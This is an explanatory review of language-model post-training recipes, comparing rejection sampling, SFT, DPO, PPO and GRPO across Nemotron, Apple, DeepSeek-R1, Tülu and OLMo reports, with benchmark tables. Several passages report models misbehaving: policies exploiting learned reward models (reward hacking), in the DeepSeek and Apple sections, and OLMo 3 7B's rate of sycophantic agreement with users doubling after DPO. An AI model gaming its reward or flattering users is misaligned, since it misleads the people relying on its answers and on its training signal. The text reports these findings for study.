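Nemotron 3, which NVIDIA introduced in December 2025, reversed one of the Nemotron-4 team's decisions. In 2024 the team had separated coding from other tasks during SFT because training on everything at once caused conflicts. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), earlier models trained on different tasks in separate stages, but the new family trains on all of them together in a single reinforcement learning run. The paper reports that scores on a range of reasoning and agent benchmarks rose steadily during that run. Both findings can hold because one concerns SFT and the other reinforcement learning.

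The team used GRPO, which, like leave-one-out REINFORCE, has no critic. Training and sampling ran asynchronously on separate hardware, so the policy had often changed by the time an answer reached the training step. The team corrected for this with masked importance sampling. This method weights each token by the same probability ratio that RAFT++ uses and drops tokens from the update when the ratio is too extreme.

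Learned reward models kept a role after this stage. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the sequence as SFT, reinforcement learning in many environments, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, and describes the work as NVIDIA's first effort to scale up reinforcement learning in post-training, though Llama-Nemotron had already had a large stage of it. For the larger model of April 2026, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports three stages:

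1. Rewards that a program can verify, across all environments at once. This is the main stage, and mixing the tasks is meant to prevent gains on one from costing another.
2. Complete software engineering tasks. These take so long to generate that they would have held up the other tasks.
3. Human feedback, to improve instruction following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction.

A final step resembles SFT on a model's own answers. The model has extra output layers that predict several tokens ahead to speed up generation, and after reinforcement learning their predictions no longer match the policy well. The team froze everything else and trained these layers on the policy's own responses, without selecting among them. Unselected samples work here because the layers only need to predict the policy's output, whereas they can't improve the policy that generated them, as the zero gradient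 in Llama 3's case showed.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model in the family that also handles images and audio. The model was trained with an adapted form of GSPO rather than GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt. GSPO is related to GRPO but compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

The type of reward model also changed. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues tested models that write out a comparison before naming the better answer. These reached at most 90.0 on RewardBench, against 94.1 for the best scoring model, and could use hundreds of tokens per verdict, while a scoring model uses the equivalent of one. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback with a generative reward model from the Nemotron 3 Ultra project, trained with a penalty on reasoning to save tokens. In this recipe, the human-feedback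 stage came before GRPO on agent tasks with checkable goals.

One of those environments simulated a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. Training in it raised the score on the public half of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for such tool use, from 48 to 56. Longer training kept improving how much of each task the model completed, but the official score, which counts only tasks completed beyond a threshold, stopped rising. The team doesn't know whether more training would have raised it further.

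## Where do other developers place rejection sampling in their pipelines?

Meta and NVIDIA used rejection sampling in their recipes mostly to build the SFT data. Other developers have used it for different purposes or left it out, and some select answers with a checking program instead of a reward model.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research lab, comes closest to Llama 3's use of rejection sampling. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling answers from other developers' models, filtering them with tests and, before DPO, training on the answers that pass.

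Other teams use rejection sampling to distill a model that has already been through preference training or reinforcement learning. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* that Apple distilled a group of its own models this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek ran SFT on the filtered answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning, then trained the result with more reinforcement learning. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describe similar loops at ByteDance and Kuaishou, respectively, for models that take images as well as text.

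Ai2's earlier recipe, from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), has no separate rejection-sampling stage. Neither does Apple's next recipe, from *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), which has the same main title as Apple's first report.

| Developer and model | Date | Order of stages | What selects or scores the answers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Rejection sampling, SFT and DPO, in six rounds | Learned reward model | Simplicity and stability |
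| Apple, on-device and server models | July 2024 | SFT, then rounds that combine rejection sampling, DPO and online RL | Learned reward model, choosing among several models' answers | Combines the strengths of differently trained models |
| Ai2, Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, online RL | No rejection-sampling stage; a verifier scores the RL stage | Improves skills with checkable answers |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | SFT, online RL, SFT on selected answers, online RL | Rules that check correctness | Adds general abilities to a reasoning model |
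| ByteDance, Seed1.5-VL | May 2025 | SFT, online RL, then correct answers into the next SFT | The verifiers from the RL stage, plus text filters | A better SFT model gave a better final model |
| Apple, on-device and server models | July 2025 | SFT, online RL | No rejection-sampling stage; a reward model and rules score the RL stage | Different rewards for preferences and for reasoning |
| Kuaishou, Keye-VL 1.5 | September 2025 | SFT, online RL, SFT on selected answers, online RL | Sampling from the RL-trained model, then a reward model | Higher scores than a single pass |
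| Ai2, OLMo 3 | Late 2025 | SFT on filtered answers, DPO, online RL | Unit tests and constraint checkers | DPO added after further SFT made the model worse |

### Apple's committee of models

Apple's 2024 report covers a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device and a larger one that runs on servers. After SFT, Apple improved both through a procedure it calls iTeC, for "iterative teaching committee". A round goes as follows:

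1. Apple assembles a committee of its most promising recent models. Some come from SFT, some from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, some from DPO or IPO (a variant of DPO with a squared loss), and some from online reinforcement learning. The best models of earlier rounds also stay on.
2. Annotators compare answers from committee members, and Apple updates its reward model with the new comparisons.
3. Apple trains a new set of models with each of these methods, and they join the next committee.

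To distill a committee of models into one model, Apple samples several answers to each prompt from every member and keeps the answer that the newest reward model scores highest. The Llama 3 team also sampled answers from more than one checkpoint, but it chose a checkpoint for each skill, whereas Apple's method can select a different model's answer for each prompt.

Suppose one committee member scores 2.0 on a math problem and 0.5 on a letter to a landlord, and another scores 0.8 and 1.5. A developer who picked a single teacher by average score would choose the first, 1.25 against 1.15, and train on its weak letter. Choosing the better response for each prompt keeps the first model's math answer and the second model's letter, for an average of 1.75.

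Committee members trained by reinforcement learning were already optimized for a reward model, so some of their answers score highly because of its errors. Sampling from an SFT model alone doesn't carry this risk. Updating the reward model on fresh comparisons of committee answers should correct some of these errors before they affect the SFT data.

Gunter and colleagues found that rejection-sampling fine-tuning was more effective for teaching instruction following and writing, while methods that also learn from bad answers (online reinforcement learning, DPO and IPO) were better at improving reasoning, such as math. They give no scores to support this in the main text.

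The claim seems to conflict with Llama 3, where SFT appeared to teach more of the reasoning and DPO mainly shaped conversation. But Meta checked its math solutions against known answers before training on them. Apple did the same for its synthetic math data, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that the filtered answers improved the models' math "by a large margin". SFT on selected answers may therefore teach math well when they are selected by checking them against known answers, and less well when they are selected with a reward model.

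Apple also used a form of best-of-n for code. Its model wrote interview-style questions from 71 programming topics, then unit tests and several solutions for each question. For each question, Apple ran every solution against every test and kept the one that passed the most. This produced 12,000 examples for SFT.

Apple found that larger models needed careful work on data quality, while small ones improved enormously with more distillation prompts, so it trained the final on-device model on more than a million committee answers.

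Apple also used best-of-n sampling when choosing among SFT checkpoints. It checked how far best-of-n could raise each checkpoint's reward, to see how much room reinforcement learning would have to improve it. According to Interconnects, this suggests that the best SFT model doesn't necessarily lead to the best final model. One reason may be that a checkpoint whose answers are all alike leaves little to select from.

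Apple's online algorithm, MDLOO, estimates the advantage with the leave-one-out average that Ahmadian and colleagues had recommended. It replaces PPO's clipping with mirror descent policy optimization, which penalizes the KL divergence between the new policy and the policy at the start of the iteration. The reward also contains the usual KL penalty. Gunter and colleagues found that the leave-one-out estimate was crucial for stability and that MDLOO was more effective than PPO in their setting, but they again report no figures in the main text.

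Apple credits the committee and MDLOO together with a significant improvement in following instructions, so it is impossible to tell how much the rejection sampling contributed.

### Apple without the committee

Apple's 2025 report describes a shorter sequence of SFT and then reinforcement learning, with RLOO as the main algorithm. The post-training section doesn't mention the committee, DPO or rejection sampling by name, but Apple still filtered synthetic math and coding answers for the SFT stage by executing code, checking known answers or taking a majority vote.

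The section doesn't explain the change, but it describes two developments that made online reinforcement learning more attractive. The first is an asynchronous training system, which matched the performance of Apple's earlier synchronous one with 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less compute time. The second is a mixture of rewards, in which a learned reward model scored general text and image prompts and rules checked answers to math and science problems. Apple's committee had combined separately trained models with different strengths, and a single run with several kinds of reward could serve much the same purpose.

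Apple also began to use a reward model to select prompts. Human graders had disagreed on 20–30% of its preference data, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. Apple therefore trained a separate reward model to predict how consistent the preference labels for a prompt would be. It then ran reinforcement learning on the prompts with the highest predicted consistency from each group of similar prompts.

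Compared with the previous text-only prompt set, the new one raised results by 4% on Arena-Hard, 7% on AlpacaEval and 5% on a set of 500 math problems. Human graders' overall satisfaction rose by only 1.3–2.0%, depending on the region. The human figures are the better guide to what users would notice, and they suggest that the automatic benchmarks overstated the gain.

Human graders saw a clear benefit from reinforcement learning (RL) as a whole. In Apple's multilingual evaluations, the RL-trained model won 16 comparisons against the SFT model for every 9 it lost.

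### DeepSeek-R1: correct answers between two runs of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's recipe grew out of an experiment that skipped SFT. Its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what a model could discover, so they trained the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base directly with GRPO. The reward came from rules that checked whether the final answer was right and the response had the required format. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, and did poorly on general tasks such as writing.

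R1 was the attempt to keep the reasoning and fix the rest. DeepSeek trained it in four stages:

1. *Cold-start SFT.* The model trained on thousands of long reasoning examples, many of them derived from R1-Zero's answers.
2. *Reinforcement learning on reasoning.* GRPO used the same kinds of rules, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. *Rejection sampling and SFT.* DeepSeek collected answers from the model that stage 2 had produced, filtered them, and mixed them with general data for another round of SFT.
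4. *Reinforcement learning on everything.* Rules scored the reasoning tasks, and learned reward models scored the general ones.

According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek used a rule-based filter in the third stage to keep only correct responses, which left 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, either taken from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data or generated by DeepSeek-V3.

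The first stage had already used the same kind of filter. For each prompt, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero answers at a temperature of 1.0 and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. It used a mathematics library to compare expressions and further rules to remove answers with repetition or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the remaining answers in a more natural style. Human annotators supplied examples and checked the results.

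Checking code is harder, because a wrong program can pass weak tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems whose official test cases weren't public and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generate tests for them. It discarded the tests that known correct programs failed, then chose from the rest those that caught known wrong programs. Meta describes no such safeguard for Llama 3's synthetic coding data.

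DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. The last stage included general prompts that required such models, but DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

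The scores after each stage show what the filtered SFT did and didn't achieve. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Aider-Polyglot | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 1534 | 6.7 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
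| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1687 | 25.6 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After rejection sampling and SFT | 78.1 | 1746 | 44.8 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After the second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 2029 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The third stage preserved the reasoning gains and added 19.2 points on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to the general data and code engineering data it added at this stage, so the filtered answers probably served mainly to keep the model from forgetting how to reason while it learned other things. Meta had mixed older samples into Llama 2's training data for a similar reason. Some scores fell in the third stage, including accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, which dropped from 91.9% to 86.4% and recovered in the next stage.

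Most of the improvement in chat came later, from reinforcement learning with learned rewards, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy optimized for criteria close to that benchmark's.

Accounts differ on which weights the third stage started from. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that training restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base, while *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, reports that it continued from the stage 2 model. The first account is more specific because it explicitly rules out the stage 2 model. If the first account is right, the restarted model gained its reasoning ability entirely from the selected answers, as apparently happened between rounds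 of Llama 3.

DeepSeek also planned to use rejection sampling on software engineering tasks, where R1 had barely improved on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek attributes the small improvement to a lack of large-scale reinforcement learning on these tasks. Evaluating an answer takes so long that it slows reinforcement learning, because the policy can't update until the rewards arrive. Slow tests are less of a problem for rejection sampling, since the answers don't go out of date during one round. As an alternative, DeepSeek proposed evaluating answers asynchronously during reinforcement learning.

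Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls R1 the clearest documentation of a reasoning recipe and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed that recipe.

### Sending correct answers back to the start

ByteDance repeated DeepSeek's third stage in a loop to train Seed1.5-VL. The team began with a small SFT set of poor reasoning examples, which it produced by showing the pretrained model a few hand-written examples. After each release of the reinforcement-trained model, the team collected new difficult prompts, had the model answer them, and added the correct answers to the SFT data for the next release. The verifiers from the reinforcement learning stage checked correctness, and text-matching rules removed endless repetition and excessive reasoning. The released version went through four rounds.

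ByteDance did this because it had observed that a stronger SFT model led to a stronger final model after reinforcement learning. Both ByteDance and Meta ended up with SFT data that concentrated on difficult problems, although Meta's lesson from Llama 4 was that heavy SFT leaves reinforcement learning too little room to explore. Meta responded by removing easy SFT examples, whereas ByteDance was adding answers to hard prompts. ByteDance's filter still leaves out the hardest prompts, which the model never answers correctly.

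Kuaishou tested a loop of reinforcement learning and rejection-sampling SFT on Keye-VL 1.5. It sampled SFT data from the reinforcement-trained model, used a reward model to pick the best samples, ran SFT on them and then ran reinforcement learning again. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter preview model, direct reinforcement learning reached an average of 60.37 on mathematical benchmarks, and the loop reached 62.24. In a separate comparison of SFT strategies, the average on OpenCompass, a broad evaluation suite, rose from 75.32 to 76.33.

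These gains are small, and the math comparison favors the loop because the looped model had an extra phase of training. Giving the other model a second phase of reinforcement learning without the SFT in between would have shown whether the selected answers mattered.

### Tülu 3: DPO for preferences, online training for checkable answers

Tülu 3 uses SFT, then DPO, then a stage that Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For DPO, Ai2 paired answers from its own SFT model with answers from other language models, and a language model judged the pairs. This kept the pairs closer to the policy than a dataset written entirely by others would have been. In RLVR, the policy earns a reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a math problem or an instruction with a checkable constraint.

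Ai2's choice of DPO fits Lambert's view that it scales more easily than PPO. Tülu 3 then used online training for tasks where the reward was reliable and DPO where it had only judgments of quality. DeepSeek limited training on learned rewards to 400 steps, which reflects the same concern about optimizing too long for an imperfect score.

Tülu 3 is also an indirect test of Meta's recipe, because Ai2 started from the same pretrained weights as Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models. Over twelve benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 and Meta's model 74.1. The whole lead came from AlpacaEval 2 (49.8 against 33.4) and a group of safety tests (88.3 against 76.5). On the other ten benchmarks, Tülu 3 averaged 77.7 and Meta's model 78.0. The 8-billion-parameter models were also close on those ten, with Tülu 3 at 66.1 and Meta's model at 65.6.

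Ai2's open recipe, which has no rejection-sampling stage, roughly matched six rounds of Meta's recipe on most abilities. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rejection sampling, because the data also differed and Ai2 used these benchmarks while developing its recipe. Ai2 could also use answers from models that didn't exist when Meta began, which gave it some of the quality that Meta had to get by sampling from its own models.

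Ai2 kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR for OLMo 2, which it pretrained itself. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the recipe carried over, but that SFT and DPO needed much higher learning rates than on Llama 3.1.

### OLMo 3: useful pairs made from unhelpful answers

OLMo 3 has 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and its "Think" models write out their reasoning before answering. Ai2 again used SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning in that order, but with different data.

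The SFT set of about 2.3 million examples is mostly answers from two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For part of the coding data, Ai2 sampled up to 16 answers per prompt and kept those that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. For instructions with checkable constraints, a verifier removed answers that broke them. Since the test filter can keep anywhere from none to all 16 answers to a prompt, easy prompts take up more of the data, as in Chaudhry's counting puzzles.

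OLMo 3 got worse when Ai2 continued SFT on reasoning written by the stronger Qwen3 32B. Ai2 instead paired each of those answers with one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO on 200,000 such pairs. It calls this approach delta learning because the model learns from the difference in quality between two answers, so neither has to be good in itself. Ai2 doesn't score the answers with a reward model, but assumes that the larger model wrote the better one.

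In the bread example, answer A scores 0.3, slightly below the policy's average of 0.4, so SFT on A would slightly lower that average. Answer F scores −1.8. If A gets the chemistry of starch roughly right and F gets it wrong, DPO on this pair rewards correct chemistry, which can also make better answers such as D more likely. Rejection sampling would never use A because it keeps only the best answers.

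Ettinger and colleagues note that most teams building reasoning models had left preference training out, because they regarded it as a way to match human tastes. The scores of the 7-billion-parameter Think model, averaged over three runs, show why Ai2 kept it:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 43.9 |
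| DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 50.6 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 64.6 | 75.2 | 88.2 | 52.1 |

DPO raised mathematics and coding scores by 5 to 7 points and slightly lowered instruction following. That matches Apple's claim that methods using negative examples help reasoning most. Reinforcement learning then added 12.3 points on IFEval, where a program can compute the reward, but little on coding. Ai2 based this stage on GRPO and extended it beyond Tülu 3's tasks to code and general chat, using a language model to judge chat responses. Ai2 later lengthened the 32-billion-parameter model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps and stopped for lack of compute while scores were still rising.

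Delta learning also passes on unintended differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which OLMo 3 7B agreed with users to please them more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Its preference data included 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. When the researchers trained on each set separately, the delta-learning pairs produced more sycophancy. This is probably because the two Qwen models differ in more than reasoning ability, and DPO strengthens whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

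### Rejection sampling as a final repair

*Never Stop Thinking* (September 2026) uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the last stage of its recipe, without a reward model. The recipe trains agents that reason and call tools while they hold a spoken conversation. An earlier stage distilled a teacher model into the agent using the agent's own attempts. During that stage, the agent picked up a habit of speaking its private reasoning aloud, including lines such as "I need to wait for the full sentence". In addition, 39% of the attempts it trained on were wrong, because the distillation didn't check whether a whole attempt succeeded.

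The repair samples four attempts at each training scenario, keeps only those that pass every automatic check, and continues SFT on them. The outcome must be correct, the agent must follow the conversation protocol without voicing its reasoning or talking too much before the final answer, and multi-step questions must involve at least two tool calls. The check for leaked reasoning alone discarded 34% of fresh attempts. The researchers deliberately left out language-model judges and the teacher so that selection would use exactly the benchmark's criterion.

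Such a filter suits faults that a program can detect and that the model avoids at least some of the time. On 200 test scenarios, the final checkpoint scored 72.0 after one round of filtering and 70.0 after two on one of the paper's measures, and 63.5 and 68.5 on the other. The confidence intervals extend 6 to 7 points in each direction, so neither change is distinguishable from noise.

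## What happens when only the training method changes?

Developers' reports seldom isolate the effect of the training method. Even Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, which share pretrained weights, differ in both data and method. Between releases, a team usually switches to a new pretrained model, adds preference data, improves the reward model's accuracy and changes the number of rounds, then publishes scores that reflect all these changes together. It has probably also tuned the method it adopted more carefully than the one it dropped.

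When a recipe runs in rounds, the training method also changes the data collected for later rounds. Llama 2's annotators compared answers from Meta's latest models. If Meta had started with PPO, the annotators would have seen different answers, the reward model would have learned from different comparisons, and the next round would have started from a different model. A controlled study has to use one fixed dataset, which makes its results easier to interpret but less representative of what developers do.

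The choice of data can matter more than the choice of method. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues at Ai2 and the University of Washington ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, starting from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with SFT. The SFT model averaged 56.8 over 11 benchmarks. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with a version of UltraFeedback that combined separate ratings of several aspects of each answer. Replacing DPO with PPO on five of the datasets raised the average by only 0.7 points.

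PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO on both Chatbot Arena's 2023 votes and UltraFeedback. But the PPO model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes scored 55.9, and the DPO model trained on UltraFeedback scored 61.0. If two labs had each published one of these models, a reader comparing their reports would wrongly conclude that DPO is about five points better.

### One set of preferences, several methods

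In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same preferences for PPO, DPO, best-of-n sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which they call expert iteration. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 instructions, sampled pairs of answers to another 10,000, and collected a preference for each pair. They ran the experiment with preferences from crowdworkers and, separately, from 13 simulated annotators. They made the simulated annotators by prompting OpenAI's models in different ways, and flipped a quarter of the simulated labels used for training to imitate human inconsistency.

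The table shows the percentage of 805 test instructions on which the judges preferred the model's answer to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Language models supplied the training preferences and judged the results in the simulated column, while people did both in the human column. The standard error is about 1.7 points.

| Method | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only (starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
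| More SFT, on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 46.8 | not tested |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

PPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 4.9 points with simulated feedback and by 9.4 with human feedback. With human feedback, rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved on the starting point by only 1.4 points, which is within the noise. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also fell 3 to 5 points short of best-of-n sampling, although it trained on the answers that best-of-n had selected. Dong and colleagues' RAFT models had also fallen short of best-of-n. Dubois and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't easily reproduce the gain from selecting the best answers, and that this may be why more complex algorithms such as PPO are useful. However, their expert iteration generates answers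 once and then fine-tunes, so it doesn't test the repeated rounds that RAFT depends on.

Training on the preferred answer of each pair didn't help, perhaps because it selects from only two answers. The best-of-2 distribution has a KL divergence from the policy of at most log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, compared with 5.93 nats for best-of-1,024. A reward model fitted to the same pairs can score as many new answers as the developer samples, which allows much stronger selection.

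The source of the labels mattered about as much as the method. In human evaluations, PPO won 55% of comparisons when trained on human preferences, 50% when trained on preferences from a single consistent GPT-4 prompt, and 43% when trained on preferences from the noisy simulated annotators, which was no better than the SFT model's 44%.

The labels could also change which method performed best. With human preferences or the noisy simulation, win rates rose and then fell as PPO, best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning optimized more strongly for reward. With the consistent GPT-4 labels, win rates didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, whereas PPO did better with human preferences.

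Some of the gains probably came from longer answers, which both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred. Answers averaged 278 characters for the SFT model, 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO. (The paper gives the PPO figure in "tokens", but its models could write at most 300 tokens, so the figure must be in characters.) The experiment was also limited to one 7-billion-parameter model and fairly simple, single-turn instructions.

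### PPO against DPO on the same labels

Dubois and colleagues tested DPO only in simulation, where it tied with PPO. Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods more thoroughly a year later. For each of five datasets, they trained Tülu 2 13B directly with DPO, and separately trained a reward model of the same size on the same pairs and then ran PPO on the same prompts. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

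| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

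The SFT model scored 45.1 in coding and 56.6 in truthfulness. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but the gaps ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points.

PPO led DPO by 2.3 points in safety on average, but nearly all of that lead came from Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to have rewarded toxic answers. Training on that dataset lowered safety by 24 points with DPO and 12 with PPO. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other in safety. PPO's average lead of 1.3 points in reasoning may have come from its models being far more likely to work through a math problem step by step without examples of how to do so.

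The comparison holds the labels fixed, but PPO also uses a separate reward model, newly generated answers and much more compute. Any of these could explain its lead, and Zhang and colleagues' results with iterative DPO suggest that the separate reward model accounts for part of it. The study omits iterative DPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which would have helped separate these causes.

Ivison and colleagues also changed the reward model while keeping PPO fixed. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's average from 62.2 to 62.8, about the same improvement as switching from DPO to PPO. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. The same two reward models differed much more in best-of-16 sampling, with averages of 61.1 and 56.9 on the benchmarks that require written answers. Training a 13-billion-parameter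 reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, yet the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly less than before. In NVIDIA's experiments, by contrast, a reward model with a higher RewardBench score improved PPO's results.

PPO can also use prompts that nobody has labeled. When Ivison and colleagues ran it on GSM8K's own training questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. DPO would have needed preference pairs for those questions. The advantage depended on a strong reward model. With the smaller one trained on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse using math prompts than using UltraFeedback's own prompts.

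The study recommends PPO with a large reward model. Five months later, Ai2 still used DPO for the preference stage of Tülu 3, whose lead researcher, Lambert, had also worked on the study. PPO's average gain of 0.7 points may not have been worth the slow generation and extra models it requires.

### Why DPO can go wrong outside its data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, April 2024) offered a theoretical reason to expect PPO to do better. The DPO loss contains only the answers in the preference pairs, so it doesn't control the probability of any other answer.

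The bread example shows the problem. Suppose that the reference model gives each of the eight answers a probability of 1/8, and DPO trains on the single pair D over F. Because the two answers start out equally likely, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities under the policy. Both of the following policies make D 24 times as likely as F, so they have the same loss:

| Answer | Score | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
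|---|---|---|---|
| D (chosen) | 2.1 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| F (rejected) | −1.8 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| C | −0.9 | 0.125 | 0.975 |
| The other five, each | −0.2 to 1.7 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average score | | 0.85 | −0.83 |

Policy 1 improves on the starting average of 0.4, while policy 2 nearly always gives a bad answer. PPO would soon sample C, the reward model would score it low, and the update would make it less likely. DPO does not sample during training, so it would not get this correction.

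Xu and colleagues turn this idea into a two-part theorem. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss rewritten in terms of the policy, so the two have the same minimum. If a reward model fits the preference data as well as possible and PPO finds the best policy for it, that policy also minimizes the DPO loss. DPO can therefore reach any bad policy that PPO reaches by exploiting a flaw in such a reward model.

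The theorem's other part is that DPO has additional solutions, which PPO can't reach. The proof uses three answers. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of one half each and never writes y₃, and the data contain one pair, y₁ over y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

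which reaches its minimum when b = 0, whatever positive value a has. A policy that writes y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time is therefore a perfect solution for DPO. PPO can't produce it, because the KL penalty on an answer that the reference never writes is infinite.

This part of the theorem requires some answer to have zero probability, but a language model gives every answer some probability, however small. Every policy that minimizes the DPO loss then corresponds to a reward function that fits the preference data equally well, and PPO would arrive at the same policy if given that reward function. So the theorem doesn't prove that PPO is safer for real language models. In practice, the outcome depends on which of the many solutions training finds, and that depends on how well the reward model scores answers outside its training data.

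Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using small neural networks, eight prompts, eight possible answers, and preference data that covered only some of the pairs. Both the reward model and the DPO policy overrated some answers that the data didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. In PPO, the KL penalty kept the probability of these answers low, and PPO found the best policy.

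With real preference data, they found that DPO did better when they narrowed the gap between the model's own answers and those in the dataset, and that PPO needs large batches, advantages rescaled to a common range, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. With these settings, PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, which covered dialogue and code. In the most striking result, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model scored 22.4% on a set of competitive programming problems, against 16.4% for DeepMind's AlphaCode. As is usual in comparisons between developers, though, the two are different models with different pretraining. Ivison and colleagues point out that this work covers a limited set of tasks and doesn't examine the effect of the reward model.

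### Leaving out rejection sampling before DPO

If DPO works badly on answers far from the policy, SFT on good answers before DPO should help by bringing the policy closer to them. Llama 3's recipe used this order, but Meta published no test of it. Two studies from 2026 tested it, though neither used a learned reward model to choose the SFT answers.

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. Their training had three stages:

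1. SFT on explanations of 40,000 reactions by a stronger model, Kimi K3, which had seen the correct products.
2. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model wrote eight answers for each reaction and trained on those that gave the correct product.
3. DPO on the model's own answers, pairing a correct answer with the wrong one whose product was most similar to the right product. The loss included an SFT term on the correct answer.

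A program selected the answers by checking whether the predicted molecule exactly matched the one recorded in a database of patented reactions. To measure what stage 2 contributed, the researchers also ran DPO directly after stage 1. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 test reactions that each model predicted correctly.

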